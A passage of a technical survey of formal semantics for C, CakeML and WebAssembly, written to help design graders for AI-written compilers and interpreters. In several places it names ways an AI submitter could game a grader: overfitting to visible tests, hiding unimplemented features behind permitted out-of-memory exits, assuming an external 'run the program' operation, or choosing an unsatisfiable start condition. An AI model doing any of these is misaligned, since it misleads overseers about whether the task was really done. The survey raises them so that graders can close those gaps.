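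K turns such a definition into an interpreter, since running a program only means applying rules until none fits. The interpreter for C, kcc, replaces a compiler on the command line. Its "compiled" file contains the C semantics and the parsed program.

Ellison and Roșu tested their K semantics of C on GCC's torture tests, a collection of programs meant to run on any machine. From the original 1,093 tests, they removed 267 that needed GCC extensions, particular machines or features beyond the core language. They then removed 50 more that broke the C standard, mostly through signed overflow or reads of uninitialized memory. Of the remaining 776, the semantics handled 770, compared with 768 for GCC, 771 for Intel's compiler and 763 for Clang, all with optimization off.

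The 99.2% was measured after the developers had used all the tests for development. At first they used only a random 30%, and the definition passed 514 of the 541 programs it had never run. That 95% is the better estimate of how it would do on new programs. Tests for an AI's interpreter should be held back in the same way, because the AI can fit its code to any test it sees. The torture tests also exercised only 805 of the definition's 887 core rules.

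### Catching undefined behaviour

Some programs with undefined behaviour get stuck in K because no rule covers what they do. The multiplication rules give a value when the product fits the type and wrap the product when the type is unsigned, but no rule covers a signed product that is too large. Most undefined behaviour is harder to exclude. A rule that turns a dereference into the location it points to is right for every correct program, but it also lets `*NULL;` run, because nothing uses the result. Hathhorn and colleagues restrict the rule to cases where the type is not `void`, the object still exists, and the offset is inside the object.

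Other cases need extra cells. The cell `locs-written` contains every location written since the last sequence point, a point where C requires earlier side effects to be complete, such as the end of a statement. The rules for reads and writes apply only to locations outside this set, and each sequence point empties it. The semantics also tags pointers with the array or union member they came from, which catches the write past the first row of `a`.

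The C11 standard lists 203 categories of undefined behaviour, of which 77 concern the core language and most of the rest the library and preprocessing. Covering the 77 nearly doubled the definition, to 2,155 rules. Hathhorn and colleagues then wrote 261 test programs, each with a correct counterpart to expose false alarms. They gave these results for some of the tools they tried:

| Tool | Tests passed | Categories detected, of 77 |
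|---|---|---|
| kcc, 2015 version | 99.2% | 77 |
| CompCert's interpreter, version 2.3pl2 | 53.3% | 45 |
| Frama-C Value Analysis | 47.9% | 45 |
| kcc, 2012 version | 37.2% | 35 |
| Valgrind | 5.4% | 5 |

The people who wrote the tests also wrote the winning tool, so its score is less impressive than it looks, and CompCert has changed since 2014. The old kcc's score is more informative because the same definition passed 99.2% of the torture tests but missed most of the undefined programs. A semantics that is nearly perfect on correct programs can therefore still accept undefined ones.

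### One program under both definitions

The following program assigns to `x` twice in one expression, and C doesn't fix which assignment comes first:

```c
int main(void) {
  int x = 0;
  return (x = 1) + (x = 2);
}
```

In the C standard, two writes to the same variable without a sequence point between them are undefined behaviour.

| Step | CompCert C | K |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `(x = 1) + (x = 2)`, x is 0 | `locs-written` is empty |
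| Left assignment | `1 + (x = 2)`, x is 1 | `locs-written` contains x |
| Right assignment | `1 + 2`, x is 2 | x is already in the set, so the program gets stuck |
| Addition | `3` | |

CompCert's *Module Csem* also allows the right operand to be evaluated first. The value of an assignment is the value it stores, so the sum is 3 again and only the final value of `x` differs. In CompCert C, the program therefore always terminates with exit code 3. In K, it has no defined result in either order.

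Hathhorn and colleagues got 3 when they compiled the program with Clang and Intel's compiler, but 4 with GCC. The C standard allows both results because the program's behavior is undefined. A compiler whose output gives 4 would still violate a theorem stated with CompCert C. Submitters need to know this in advance, and also that signed overflow wraps in CompCert.

CompCert C does reject some expressions of this kind. *Module Csem* discusses `(x = 1) + (10 / x)` with `x` initially 0, which divides by zero only if the right operand is evaluated first. A compiler may choose either order, so the semantics treats the expression as going wrong if any order does. If `x` is initially 5, CompCert C allows two results, 11 if the left operand is evaluated first and 3 if the right one is. In C this expression is undefined for every initial value of `x`, because it reads and writes `x` with no sequence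 point between. By default kcc follows one order, and it would miss the conflict if it read `x` before the assignment. The grader should therefore use kcc's search mode, which tries the other orders.

A compiler cannot always tell whether a program has undefined behavior, so it cannot simply refuse those that do. Inria's blog post *Non-determinism and sequence points in C* gives the example `(x = 3) + (*p = 10)`, where `p` is returned by an arbitrary function `f`. The expression is undefined exactly when `f` returns the address of `x`, and no algorithm can decide that for every `f`.

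### Choosing a definition

The C standard leaves some choices to each implementation, such as the size of an `int`. CompCert uses 32 bits, while the K definition has a setting for it. Ellison and Roșu discuss `1000 * 1000`, which overflows if an `int` has 16 bits. A grader of a compiler for a 16-bit microcontroller would therefore have to change CompCert's definition, but could set the K definition to 2 bytes. The other main differences are these:

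| | CompCert C | K semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Signed overflow | Wraps around | Undefined |
| Two unsequenced writes to one variable | Allowed, in either order | Undefined |
| Storing a `long` and reading it as an `int` | Allowed; reads the stored bytes | Undefined |
| Variable-length arrays | Omitted | Included |
| `setjmp` and `longjmp` | Omitted | Included |
| Floating-point numbers | Fully formalized, with proofs | Borrowed from K's own arithmetic |
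| Proofs | A whole optimizing compiler | None in the 2012 and 2015 papers |

`setjmp` saves the current point of execution so that `longjmp` can return to it later. Defining them in K takes a few rules, because a rule can copy the `k` cell as data. In CompCert's semantics, an external call can only return a value and a new memory, so it cannot resume execution elsewhere.

CompCert 3.17, released in February 2026, works with Rocq 9.1, and in March 2026 the compiler passed qualification for an avionics computer on ATR 42/72 aircraft. The definitions of C and Clight are open source under the LGPL, but most of the compiler and its proofs are under a licence that allows only "evaluation, research, educational and personal purposes". AbsInt sells commercial licences. The K definition of C is in a public repository, and its 2015 evaluation used GCC 4.8.2 and Clang 3.4. Before relying on it, a grader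 should check its licence and whether it still runs on a current version of K.

A third semantics, Cerberus, comes from the University of Cambridge. Its developers studied the C standard closely and surveyed programmers and compiler writers about the parts it leaves unclear. Cerberus translates C into a small language called Core, which makes the order of evaluation and the checks for undefined behaviour explicit. Its tool can list every result a small program may have. Its main addition is a careful account of pointer provenance, the question of whether a pointer's validity depends on how the program computed it. Hathhorn and colleagues found the standard often unclear on how long provenance matters. Where CompCert and K disagree about a test program, Cerberus can help the grader decide whether the test is fair.

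### What each definition can grade

**An optimization pass inside CompCert.** CompCert is the better choice here. The AI writes the pass as a Rocq function, for example from RTL to RTL (RTL is the intermediate language where CompCert does most of its optimizations), and proves a forward simulation for it. The grader inserts the pass into the chain and rebuilds the final theorem, whose statement doesn't change. Teams outside the original project already extend CompCert. Chamois CompCert, for instance, is a fork with its own ARM back end (*The CompCert verified compiler*, 2026). Wang and colleagues report that AI agents have also added optimizations to CompCert and to its Lean port while keeping the theorem. If an algorithm is too hard to prove correct, the submitter can instead prove that a checker for its output is correct, as CompCert does for register allocation.

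**A new back end from Clight.** The AI writes a compiler from Clight to a target machine and proves it correct against the semantics of both. The grader supplies the machine's semantics, which becomes part of the trusted base. For ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V or x86, the grader can reuse CompCert's assembly semantics. The AI's proof can be composed with CompCert's proof of its first pass, which translates CompCert C to Clight. This gives a theorem about C without the AI having to handle side effects in expressions.

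**A C interpreter.** If the AI writes its interpreter in Rocq, it can prove the interpreter sound for CompCert C. CompCert includes an executable version of its semantics, *Module Cexec*, which a submitter could study or copy, so the grader should also ask for something Cexec lacks, such as speed. If the interpreter is in another language, the grader can only compare results on test programs, and needs the full set of permitted results to do so. For example, Ellison and Roșu give an expression whose six function calls can print their names in 15 different orders, and kcc's search mode found all 15.

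Slow execution limits these comparisons. In 2012, kcc ran 93% of the torture tests in under ten seconds each, but 1% took between five hours and three days. GCC needed about 0.05 seconds per test. CompCert also has an interpreter, and the CompCert manual has sections on using it to explore undefined behaviour and evaluation orders.

**An undefined-behaviour detector.** K is the better choice because CompCert defines much of the behaviour a detector should report. A detector proved complete for CompCert C could ignore signed overflow, and one that reported it would seem to raise false alarms by that standard. The 261 test pairs are a good start for a grader, who should add new ones because an AI may have seen the published set. Hathhorn and colleagues aimed at maximally portable C, so kcc rejects some programs that work on every common machine, such as those with certain bit operations that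 would be a problem only on machines with a negative zero. An AI-written detector that accepts these programs isn't necessarily wrong.

The grader cannot require a tool to detect all undefined behaviour in every C program. Hathhorn and colleagues show that monitoring one run of a deterministic program for every undefined behaviour is feasible. For a program that makes random choices, a monitor may have to track too many possible states, and the problem is undecidable for programs with several threads.

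kcc is also useful for vetting the tests themselves. Regehr, in *An Executable Semantics For C Is Useful*, says it is surprisingly hard to tell whether a random C function is well-defined, and he needs to know before he can use it to test a compiler. Official test suites contain mistakes too, as the 50 invalid torture tests show. Hathhorn and colleagues found six problems in a suite from NIST, the US standards institute, where supposedly correct programs had undefined behaviour. If a submission fails on such a program, the failure shows nothing about the submission.

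Neither Clight nor the K semantics lets a grader directly prove the correctness of a whole C compiler written in a language like Rust, such as the one from Carlini's agents. Someone would first have to rewrite each of its passes as a Rocq function and prove simulations for those functions. Even then, the theorem would cover only the Rocq version, and the Rust code could differ from it. Unless the submitter writes the compiler in the prover from the start, the grader has to test it or check its output one program at a time.

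## ML: the CakeML semantics

CakeML is a programming language based on a substantial subset of Standard ML. It has modules, user-defined datatypes, pattern matching, exceptions, mutable arrays and a foreign function interface, through which programs do input and output. The CakeML developers defined the language in the HOL4 proof assistant and wrote its compiler as HOL4 functions. The latest version of the compiler uses eight intermediate languages and produces machine code for six processor architectures. Kanabar (2023), a thesis on compiler verification, lists only two general-purpose compilers with an end-to-end proof, CompCert and CakeML.

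CakeML avoids some of the problems that C causes for a grader. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) reports a proof that a type-correct program never goes wrong, so a type check establishes the premise "p cannot go wrong". CakeML's integers also have no largest value, so `x + 1 > x` is true for every integer x, and any compiler may replace it with `true`.

### An evaluator with a clock

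CakeML's semantics is an interpreter that takes an expression straight to its final result, as big-step rules do. It carries fuel, called the clock, so that HOL4 accepts it as a function that always terminates. This style is called functional big-step semantics. In *Functional Big-step Semantics*, Owens, Myreen and colleagues advise lowering the clock only where the interpreter calls itself on something no smaller than the current expression. In a functional language this happens at function calls, because a function's body can be larger than the call.

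Take an ML function that counts down to zero:

```
fun down n = if n = 0 then 0 else down (n - 1)
```

The rule for a call, simplified from the one that Owens and colleagues give for a small functional language, is

```
eval(f e, env, clock) =
  case eval(e, env, clock) of
    (Value v, c) => if c = 0 then (Timeout, 0)
                    else eval(body of f, {argument = v}, c - 1)
  | (other, c)   => (other, c)
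```

The last line passes errors, exceptions and timeouts upwards unchanged. The rules for conditionals and subtraction leave the clock alone, so `down 2` costs three units, one for each call:

| Clock at the start | Calls that go ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Timeout |
| 1 | `down 2` | Timeout |
| 2 | `down 2`, `down 1` | Timeout |
| 3 or more | `down 2`, `down 1`, `down 0` | 0 |

If the argument is negative, it never reaches zero. With a clock of 0, the first call times out. If all negative arguments time out with a clock of c, they also time out with a clock of c + 1, because the first call uses one unit and then calls `down` on another negative number with a clock of c. By induction, `down` times out on negative arguments at every starting clock, which is the definition of divergence. A program terminates if some starting clock gives a result.

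If a program produces output, running it with a larger clock may produce more. The trace of an endless run is the limit of the traces as the clock grows, and it may be infinite. This definition makes sense only if a larger clock never changes output that has already appeared. Owens and colleagues also prove for their example language that if a program finishes with one clock, it gives the same result with every larger clock. A grader should ask for proofs of both properties for any new language defined in this style.

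To run a test program, the grader sets the clock to a very large number and evaluates the program. A semantics written as a relation needs a separate interpreter and a proof that the interpreter matches the semantics.

The same definition is convenient in proofs. HOL4 derives an induction principle from the function, with one case per equation. Owens and colleagues compared a functional and a relational semantics for a small language with C-like `for` loops. The function needed one equation for the loop, while the relation needed six rules, several with nearly identical premises, and more rules for runs that never terminate. Their correctness proof for a small compiler pass took 18 lines with the function and 43 with the relation. They were advocating the functional style and the pass was tiny, so the ratio may not hold for larger work. Knothe and Bringmann, working on CompCert, also argue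 that big-step semantics suit some structural changes to loops better than small-step semantics do, although their big-step semantics is a relation.

The clock also lets one proof cover both terminating and endless programs. If a pass preserves the result of `eval` at every clock, it preserves timeouts too, so an endless program stays endless. Some passes produce code that needs extra clock. For these passes, if the source program times out at c, the compiled code times out at some larger value, and therefore also at c.

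Passes that remove calls cause the opposite problem, since the compiled code may finish where the source times out. To prevent this, CakeML's intermediate languages have a `Tick` instruction that only lowers the clock, and a late pass deletes it. An AI that writes an inlining pass has to make the pass leave a `Tick` for each call it removes, or prove some other way that the pass preserves divergence.

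Functional big-step semantics does not suit concurrency, because the interpreter finishes one expression before it starts the next and cannot interleave two threads.

### The theorem about the compiler

In the notation of the earlier sections, the theorem for the compiler's back end is

$$\text{compile}(p) = \text{OK}(a) \,\wedge\, p \text{ cannot go wrong} \,\wedge\, \text{installed}(a, s) \implies \text{Beh}(s) \subseteq \text{Beh}(p) \cup \text{Early}(p)$$

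Here s is a processor state, and Early(p) contains the runs that follow some behaviour of p up to a point and then stop with an out-of-memory error. The condition "installed" requires that the code and data are in memory and that certain registers hold the addresses of the heap and the stack. A short piece of unverified assembly code sets this up and is therefore part of the trusted base. The theorem also assumes that the outside world changes only memory outside CakeML's region and that external calls behave as the semantics models them.

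A second theorem starts from the source text and restricts when the compiler may reject it. If the compiler reports a parse error, the text has no valid parse, and if it reports a type error, the program has no type. The theorem guarantees nothing about a third kind, the compile error, which can occur in CakeML when a jump is too long for the processor's instruction format. Tan and colleagues call this error rare, and all 16 of their benchmark programs compiled for every target. A submission could return compile errors far more often, so the grader needs an acceptance corpus here too.

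The developers also had the compiler compile itself inside HOL4. A tool translates the compiler's HOL4 functions into a CakeML program and proves that the two compute the same results. HOL4 then evaluates the compiler on that program and proves exactly which bytes it outputs. Together with the correctness theorem, this proves that those bytes implement the compiler. CompCert instead relies on Rocq's extraction to OCaml and on the OCaml compiler.

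In 2019 the translation took about 9 hours and the evaluation 24 to 30. The correctness theorem doesn't depend on self-compilation, so a grader can check the proofs first and run self-compilation only for submissions that pass. Since CakeML follows the development version of HOL4, the grader should pin one version of each before handing out the task.

### What the memory clause lets through

Suppose a program debits one account, credits another and exits successfully. Its only trace is [debit, credit]. The theorem then sorts the possible behaviours of the compiled code as follows:

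| Compiled code | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| debit, credit, success | Yes |
| out of memory at once | Yes |
| debit, then out of memory | Yes |
| debit, credit, then out of memory | Yes |
| credit, then out of memory | No |
| debit, then success | No |
| debit, then an endless loop | No |

The third row is a serious failure for a bank, but the theorem permits it. Tan and colleagues suggest simple experiments to rule out a compiler whose compiled programs always stop immediately.

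Simple experiments are not enough for an AI submission, because the out-of-memory exit doesn't have to depend on how much memory is left. A submitter could compile any feature that is hard to implement or verify into this exit. For example, CakeML switches to a library for large numbers when an integer no longer fits in a machine word. A new back end could exit at that point instead and still pass every test with small numbers. A back end without a garbage collector would also satisfy the theorem, since the program would exit when the heap filled up.

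The grader should therefore test every language feature with plenty of memory. An out-of-memory exit should count as a failure unless the existing CakeML compiler also runs out under the same limits. With very little memory, an exit may be legitimate, since three of the 16 benchmarks ran out of memory when Tan and colleagues reduced the heap from 1,000 MB to 10 MB.

For many submissions, the grader can drop the out-of-memory clause from the frozen statement. Most CakeML passes satisfy the equation Beh(new) = Beh(old) for programs that cannot go wrong. The clause is needed only where the compiler fits data or the call stack into finite memory. An optimization of function calls in an early intermediate language does not impose a memory limit, so the grader should require the equation.

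Existing work could support a proved space bound for the whole back end. CakeML's list of projects includes a verified space-cost semantics, which tracks how much memory a program needs. Researchers have also extended CompCert to model stack overflow explicitly, with tools for proving stack bounds on the source program. Standard CompCert's theorem doesn't cover a real stack overflow, whereas CakeML's still guarantees that the program behaved correctly until it stopped.

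### What the definitions can grade

An optimization in one of the intermediate languages needs the least preparation. The AI writes a HOL4 function from the language to itself and proves the equation for that language's existing semantics. Bachelor's and master's students have contributed a generational garbage collector and an optimization that makes some recursive functions tail-recursive, so that they don't use up the stack. In 2019, Tan and colleagues listed common-subexpression elimination (computing a repeated expression only once) and peephole optimization (rewriting short runs of instructions) as missing. The compiler also had no optimization to remove bounds checks on arrays. Before setting one of these as a task, the grader should check that newer versions don't already have it. The grader can use the 16 benchmarks to measure whether the optimization helps.

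Around 2016, CakeML's 12 intermediate languages totalled about 5,800 lines, and the proofs about them took about 40,000. By 2019 the whole back-end development had reached about 100,000 lines. A new pass involves only a small part of this, but the AI may have to repair later proofs that depended on the form of the old code.

To add a processor, the AI writes an encoder for its instructions and proves that the encoder meets the conditions the back end requires. The grader supplies a HOL4 semantics of the processor. The grader should also write the "installed" condition on the initial machine state, because a submitter could choose one that no state satisfies. For one research processor, Silver, the CakeML project extended its proofs down to the hardware. On other targets, the processor's semantics remains in the trusted base.

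CakeML is especially useful for grading parsers and type checkers because it has separate definitions of the grammar and the typing rules. The project proved its own parser and type inferencer sound and complete, and a grader can require a submission to include proofs of the same two properties.

A front end for another language also needs a semantics for that language, while CakeML supplies the target semantics and the rest of the compiler. The CakeML project lists PureCake, for a lazy language similar to Haskell, and Kalas, which turns one description of a communicating system into a separate program for each participant. Two recent examples are for Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside code. The theorem in *Baking for Dafny* (2025) starts from the Dafny compiler's intermediate representation and covers only programs that terminate without type errors, so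 a grader who reused it would have to add a divergence clause. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) gives Dafny itself a functional big-step semantics in HOL4 that another submission could reuse.

### Pancake

Pancake is a language for device drivers and other low-level code, built on the lower parts of the CakeML compiler. Trustworthy Systems, a group at UNSW Sydney, describes it in *Pancake Systems Language* as an international collaboration centred on the group. Every value is a machine word and there are no types, according to Tanaka's slides *Pancake* (2024). The language also leaves out dynamic allocation, threads and pointers to stack variables. As a result, its whole semantics fits in a few hundred lines of HOL4 and leaves almost nothing undefined. A grader can read all of it, which is hardly practical for C.

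A grader can use the semantics to check a Pancake compiler, an optimizer or a translator from C, but not a driver written in Pancake, because the semantics doesn't define what the device should do. Shen ported more than 20 components of LionsOS, an operating system built on the seL4 microkernel, to over 5,500 lines of Pancake (*Evaluating programming languages for verified LionsOS components*). In the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), Pancake's developers describe the language as mature enough for systems engineers to port C components.

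Ethereum developers have become interested in Pancake because they want to prove block execution correct with zero-knowledge proofs, short cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly. In many designs, an Ethereum Virtual Machine interpreter compiled to RISC-V executes the blocks. The cryptographic proof shows that the compiled code ran correctly, but not that the compiler translated the interpreter correctly. The Ethereum Foundation is funding verification of such systems until the end of 2026. The developers of *evm.asm*, an experiment in writing the interpreter directly in RISC-V with proofs, are reconsidering their approach because Pancake's compiler "looks promising", but they have not announced a switch. *Proposal*, a post on the Ethereum Magicians forum, describes compiling an interpreter written in Lean or Rocq through CompCert instead.

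### AI agents and HOL4

There is little public evidence of AI agents writing HOL4 or CakeML proofs in 2025 or 2026. F\*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports that agents can now write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs, and names F\*, Pulse, Lean, Coq, Verus and Dafny "and others", but not HOL4. The closest case is in HOL Light, a related proof assistant. Bernstein (2026) points to a language model's translation of textbook proofs that became part of HOL Light's repository. The CertiRocq proof in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* concerns a compiler for another functional language and uses Rocq.

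A grader who sets a CakeML task therefore has few results to compare with, and an agent may fail because it is bad at HOL4 rather than because it cannot design the compiler pass. The compiler and its proofs are in HOL4, so a new pass or back end has to be written there. For a type checker or an interpreter, the grader could use the Isabelle version of the CakeML semantics instead.

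## WebAssembly: WasmCert and the official specification

Compilers translate languages such as C, C++ and Rust into WebAssembly, or Wasm, which runs on servers and blockchains as well as in browsers. The Wasm standard contains formal rules for syntax, typing and execution, whereas the C standard is written in prose and researchers had to build a formal semantics separately. Rossberg (2025), in *SpecTec has been adopted*, explains that the designers wrote the Wasm rules long before they derived the prose version from them by hand. Because the rules are official, people who mechanize them have little to interpret.

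WebAssembly also suits a grader because it has no undefined behaviour. An engine validates every module, including its types, before running it. A valid module can still fail, but only through a trap, a defined error that stops the run. A machine can therefore check the premise "p cannot go wrong". Traps also restrict optimisation. A compiler may delete an unused Wasm division only if it can show that the division never traps, whereas a C compiler may delete an unused division without showing that it is safe.

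WebAssembly execution is deterministic with very few exceptions, according to *4.1 Conventions* (2021), a chapter of the W3C standard. The main exceptions are the exact bits of some floating-point results, requests for more memory (which an engine may refuse), and calls to functions outside Wasm.

### One rule, twice

A program state in the standard has three parts. The store S contains the memories, functions and global variables of all modules, the frame F contains the local variables of the current function, and a list contains the instructions still to run. Values on the stack appear in that list as `const` instructions at the front. Watt, Rao and colleagues, in *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0*, give the rule for 32-bit addition as

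$$S;F;(\texttt{i32.const}\ j)(\texttt{i32.const}\ k)(\texttt{i32.add}) \hookrightarrow S;F;(\texttt{i32.const}\ (j+k))$$

The sum wraps around at 2³², a detail that the toy stack machine in the first section left out.

The standard itself groups similar instructions. W3C's *4.4 Instructions* (2021) has two rules for all numeric operations with one operand, such as negation or square root:

$$(t.\texttt{const}\ c_1)\ t.\textit{unop} \hookrightarrow (t.\texttt{const}\ c) \quad \text{if } c \in \textit{unop}_t(c_1)$$

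$$(t.\texttt{const}\ c_1)\ t.\textit{unop} \hookrightarrow \texttt{trap} \quad \text{if } \textit{unop}_t(c_1) = \{\}$$

Here t is a number type and unopₜ(c₁) is the set of permitted results. S and F are missing because these instructions neither read nor change them.

WasmCert is the mechanized version of these rules. It descends from an Isabelle development by Conrad Watt, which Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Wasm* contains. Watt wrote a separate rule for each number type. The one for 32-bit floating-point numbers, without its type markers and with `~>` for the arrow, is

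```
[ConstFloat32 c, Unop_f fop]  ~>  [ConstFloat32 (app_unop_f fop c)]
```

The official standard and WasmCert's Isabelle version have nearly the same rule for unary operations, in which a list with a constant and an operation becomes a list with one constant. But the standard allows a set of results, while the Isabelle function `app_unop_f` returns exactly one. For example, the square root of −1 is NaN ("not a number"), which has many bit patterns, and the standard allows an engine to return any of several. If an engine returns a permitted pattern other than the one `app_unop_f` returns, it is right under the standard but wrong under the Isabelle rule. The official test suite avoids this problem by accepting whole categories of NaN, and a grader who compares floating-point results should do the same.

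### WasmCert-Isabelle and WasmCert-Coq

Watt's first version covered the 2017 draft of Wasm and revealed mistakes in its rules, which the designers fixed before publication. In 2021 Watt and colleagues published two successors for Wasm 1.0, WasmCert-Isabelle and WasmCert-Coq, the latter in the proof assistant now called Rocq. Rao (2025), in *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation*, a thesis by the chief maintainer of WasmCert-Coq, compares the current state of the two:

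| | WasmCert-Isabelle | WasmCert-Coq |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the standard | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Proof of type soundness | Yes | Yes |
| Verified type checker and interpreter | Yes | Yes |
| Verified start-up of modules | Yes | Yes |
| Reading the binary format | No | Yes, but unverified |
| Arithmetic | Integers only | Integers and floating point, from CompCert's libraries |
| Official tests run | 1.0 suite | 2.0 suite without vector instructions |

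In March 2025, Rossberg credited both WasmCert-Isabelle and WasmCert-Coq with covering most of Wasm 2.0, so a grader who needs a particular 2.0 feature in Isabelle should check that it is included. According to the *WasmCert-Coq* README by Bodin, Gardner and colleagues, the project's main version also has subtyping rules from two later proposals.

Type soundness consists of two theorems. Preservation means that if a program state has a type and takes a step, the new state has the same type. Progress means that a state with a type either can take a step or has finished with a list of values or a trap. Both theorems assume that functions outside Wasm return values of the declared types and leave the store valid.

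WasmCert-Coq's interpreter is a Rocq function that Rocq translates to OCaml. After Rao fixed the bugs that testing revealed, the interpreter passed the 2.0 core suite in under two minutes. The suite contains functions that call themselves forever, and an engine passes these tests by reporting that its call stack is full. The standard sets no maximum depth, and the interpreter kept running, so Rao set a limit of 256 nested calls for the tests, the same limit as in the official reference interpreter. Any theorem about a practical interpreter needs a clause for such limits, with the safeguards that CakeML's memory clause requires.

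During the update to 2.0, Rao found five errors in the official standard:

- The rule for joining instruction sequences rejected some harmless empty blocks, namely those whose input type is a subtype of the output type.
- The rule for active element segments, which fill a module's function table at start-up, made every such segment ill-typed.
- Some rules lost track of which functions a module may hand out as references, and were too strict as a result.
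- A definition in the appendix on soundness required a memory to keep its size, although the instruction `memory.grow` enlarges it.
- The same appendix lacked a rule that lets a value of a subtype count as a value of the larger type.

All five involve types, and none changes what an instruction computes. The first three made the printed rules stricter than the designers intended, so a type checker that followed those rules exactly would have rejected valid programs.

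WasmCert-Coq had mistakes, including one in its handling of `br_table`, an instruction that jumps to one of several labels. In Wasm 2.0 these labels may expect different types, as long as the values on the stack fit all of them. WasmCert-Coq's typing rule and type checker both wrongly required every label to expect the same type. Rocq accepted the proof that the checker matched the rule, and only the official tests revealed the error. An AI that submitted a correct type checker at that time could not have proved it sound, because the checker accepted programs that the faulty rule excluded. A submission that copied the mistake would have passed. The grader should therefore run the official tests on the semantics before using it to judge submissions.

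### What to require of an interpreter

Rao's basic correctness theorem for the interpreter covers one step:

$$\text{eval}_1(S;F;es) = (S';F';\text{Normal}(es')) \implies (S;F;es) \hookrightarrow (S';F';es')$$

The theorem guarantees that if the interpreter returns a new state, the rules allow that step. It guarantees nothing when the interpreter reports a crash, so an interpreter that crashed on every instruction would satisfy it.

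Rao later closed this gap by rewriting the interpreter as what Rao calls a progressful interpreter, which returns a proof along with each result. The proof shows that the rules allow the step taken or, if the interpreter reports an error, that the state had no type. Valid modules start in a state with a type, and preservation ensures that every later state has one too, so the interpreter never reports such an error on a valid module. Rocq removes the proofs when it produces the OCaml program, so they add no running time. A grader can put both guarantees in the frozen statement without requiring this design, because a submitter may also prove them separately.

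Rao had earlier tried to get an interpreter from the progress theorem alone. A proof of progress in Rocq's constructive logic contains a method for finding the next step, and Rocq can run it. The resulting interpreter was correct by construction but slow, because at every step it had to update a proof that the program was well-typed.

### WasmRef-Isabelle

Even an interpreter without that burden can be too slow for practical use if it follows the mathematical definitions closely. Proof assistants represent a memory as a linked list of bytes, so changing one byte copies the whole list, and Wasm allocates memory in pages of 65,536 bytes. Watt and others built WasmRef-Isabelle in 2023 to get a fast interpreter without giving up the proof. Their method has three steps.

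A slow interpreter, written as a function in Isabelle, mirrors the rules of the semantics and keeps its state in ordinary lists. If the memory is [0, 0, 0, 0] and the program stores 7 at address 2, the function returns the new list [0, 0, 7, 0]. Its cases follow the instructions, so proving that the rules allow every result it returns is mostly a long case analysis.

A fast interpreter defined in Isabelle keeps memories and local variables in arrays that it changes in place. Its definition is monadic, meaning that it describes a sequence of operations on mutable state. Isabelle translates the interpreter to OCaml, where these operations act on real arrays.

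**A refinement proof between them.** Write a ↦ m for "the array a contains the elements of the list m". Each operation on an array has a specification such as

$$\{a \mapsto m \ \wedge\ i < \text{length}(m)\}\quad a[i] := b\quad \{a \mapsto m[i := b]\}$$

In words, if a contains m and the index i is in range, then after the write, a contains m with element i replaced by b. The notation comes from separation logic, a logic for programs that change memory. The proof uses such specifications to show that if both interpreters start in corresponding states and the fast one returns a result, the slow one returns the same result and ends in a corresponding state.

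Together, the proofs show that the rules allow every result the fast interpreter produces. The slow interpreter appears only in the proofs, like CompCert's intermediate languages, so a grader doesn't have to read it.

The trusted base still includes the array operations, which Rao points out are implemented outside the prover and only specified within it. It also includes Isabelle's translation to OCaml, the OCaml compiler, and any unverified code that reads modules or does floating-point arithmetic.

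Wasmtime is an engine that compiles Wasm to machine code and runs it outside the browser. To fuzz it, its developers wanted a trustworthy interpreter to compare it with on randomly generated programs. They gave up on the official reference interpreter because it was too slow and its maintainers preferred to keep its code close to the standard. The developers then adopted WasmRef-Isabelle, which was fast enough. *A verified WebAssembly interpreter in Lean*, a thesis at Chalmers University, mentions such use of verified interpreters as one motivation for writing another.

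A grader can use the same arrangement for an AI-written interpreter. The grader freezes WasmCert's rules, the assumptions about outside functions and the final theorem. The AI chooses the data structures, writes the interpreter and proves the refinement, with or without a slow interpreter in between. The grader should also fix the list of operations that may be implemented outside the prover. Otherwise a submitter could declare one external operation called "run the program", assume it meets the required specification, and produce a valid proof without verifying any of the interpreter. The official tests then cover the unproved parts, and a benchmark shows whether the interpreter is fast enough.

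The drawback of WasmRef-Isabelle's method is that it takes work to maintain. Rao judged the separation-logic proofs too hard to keep up to date as Wasm changes, and kept the existing definitions for WasmCert-Coq. In the OCaml program, a persistent array replaces the lists used for memory. It is slower than WasmRef-Isabelle's arrays on some bulk operations but didn't require a new interpreter. The labour may be less of an obstacle if an AI writes the proofs, but each version of the standard still needs a new proof.

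### CertiCoq-Wasm and the wrong shift

WasmCert can also be the target semantics for a compiler. In *CertiCoq-Wasm*, Meier, Jensen and colleagues (2025) added a Wasm back end to CertiCoq (since renamed CertiRocq), the compiler for Rocq programs from the first section. They translated one of its intermediate languages to Wasm and proved the translation correct against WasmCert-Coq, so they didn't have to write their own Wasm semantics. According to the back end's original repository, *certicoqwasm* (womeier), it is now part of the main compiler.

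Simplified, their theorem is

$$\text{compile}(e) = \text{OK}(m)\ \wedge\ e \Downarrow v \implies \text{main}_m \text{ ends with } \texttt{result} \simeq v \ \text{ or } \ \texttt{out\_of\_mem} = 1$$

where `result` and `out_of_mem` are global variables of the module m, and ≃ means that the stored bytes represent the value v. The theorem covers only programs that terminate, which is a small loss because Rocq functions always do. The memory clause has the same weakness as CakeML's. Some programs can legitimately run out of memory, because the back end has no garbage collector and limits memory to 1,920 MB.

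The proof is a forward simulation. This is sufficient because the generated code is deterministic, as it uses no floating-point operations and stops whenever a request for memory fails.

While proving that Rocq's 63-bit integers compile correctly, Meier and colleagues found that WasmCert modelled shifts incorrectly. Wasm takes the shift amount modulo the width of the number, so shifting a 32-bit number left by 33 places is the same as shifting it by one. In C, that shift is undefined. WasmCert treated shifts as C does and assumed a bound on the amount.

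The existing proofs could not have exposed the shift error. A wrong shift still produces a 32-bit integer, so type soundness holds. The interpreter and the rules share their arithmetic functions, so the interpreter was correct with respect to the wrong rule. Someone found the error while trying to prove a theorem that depended on the right answer. The project also found that the same corner case had caused an unsoundness in `vm_compute`, a fast evaluator that Rocq proofs may use.

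A failed proof may therefore be evidence that the semantics is wrong. If an AI reports an error in a rule, the grader can check the rule against the standard and run a small test on several engines. If the rule is wrong, the grader should correct it and recheck every earlier submission. The same Wasm semantics would work for grading other compilers to Wasm, such as the JavaScript compiler that AI agents have written, but each compiler also needs a trustworthy semantics for its source language.

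### SpecTec: one text for the whole standard

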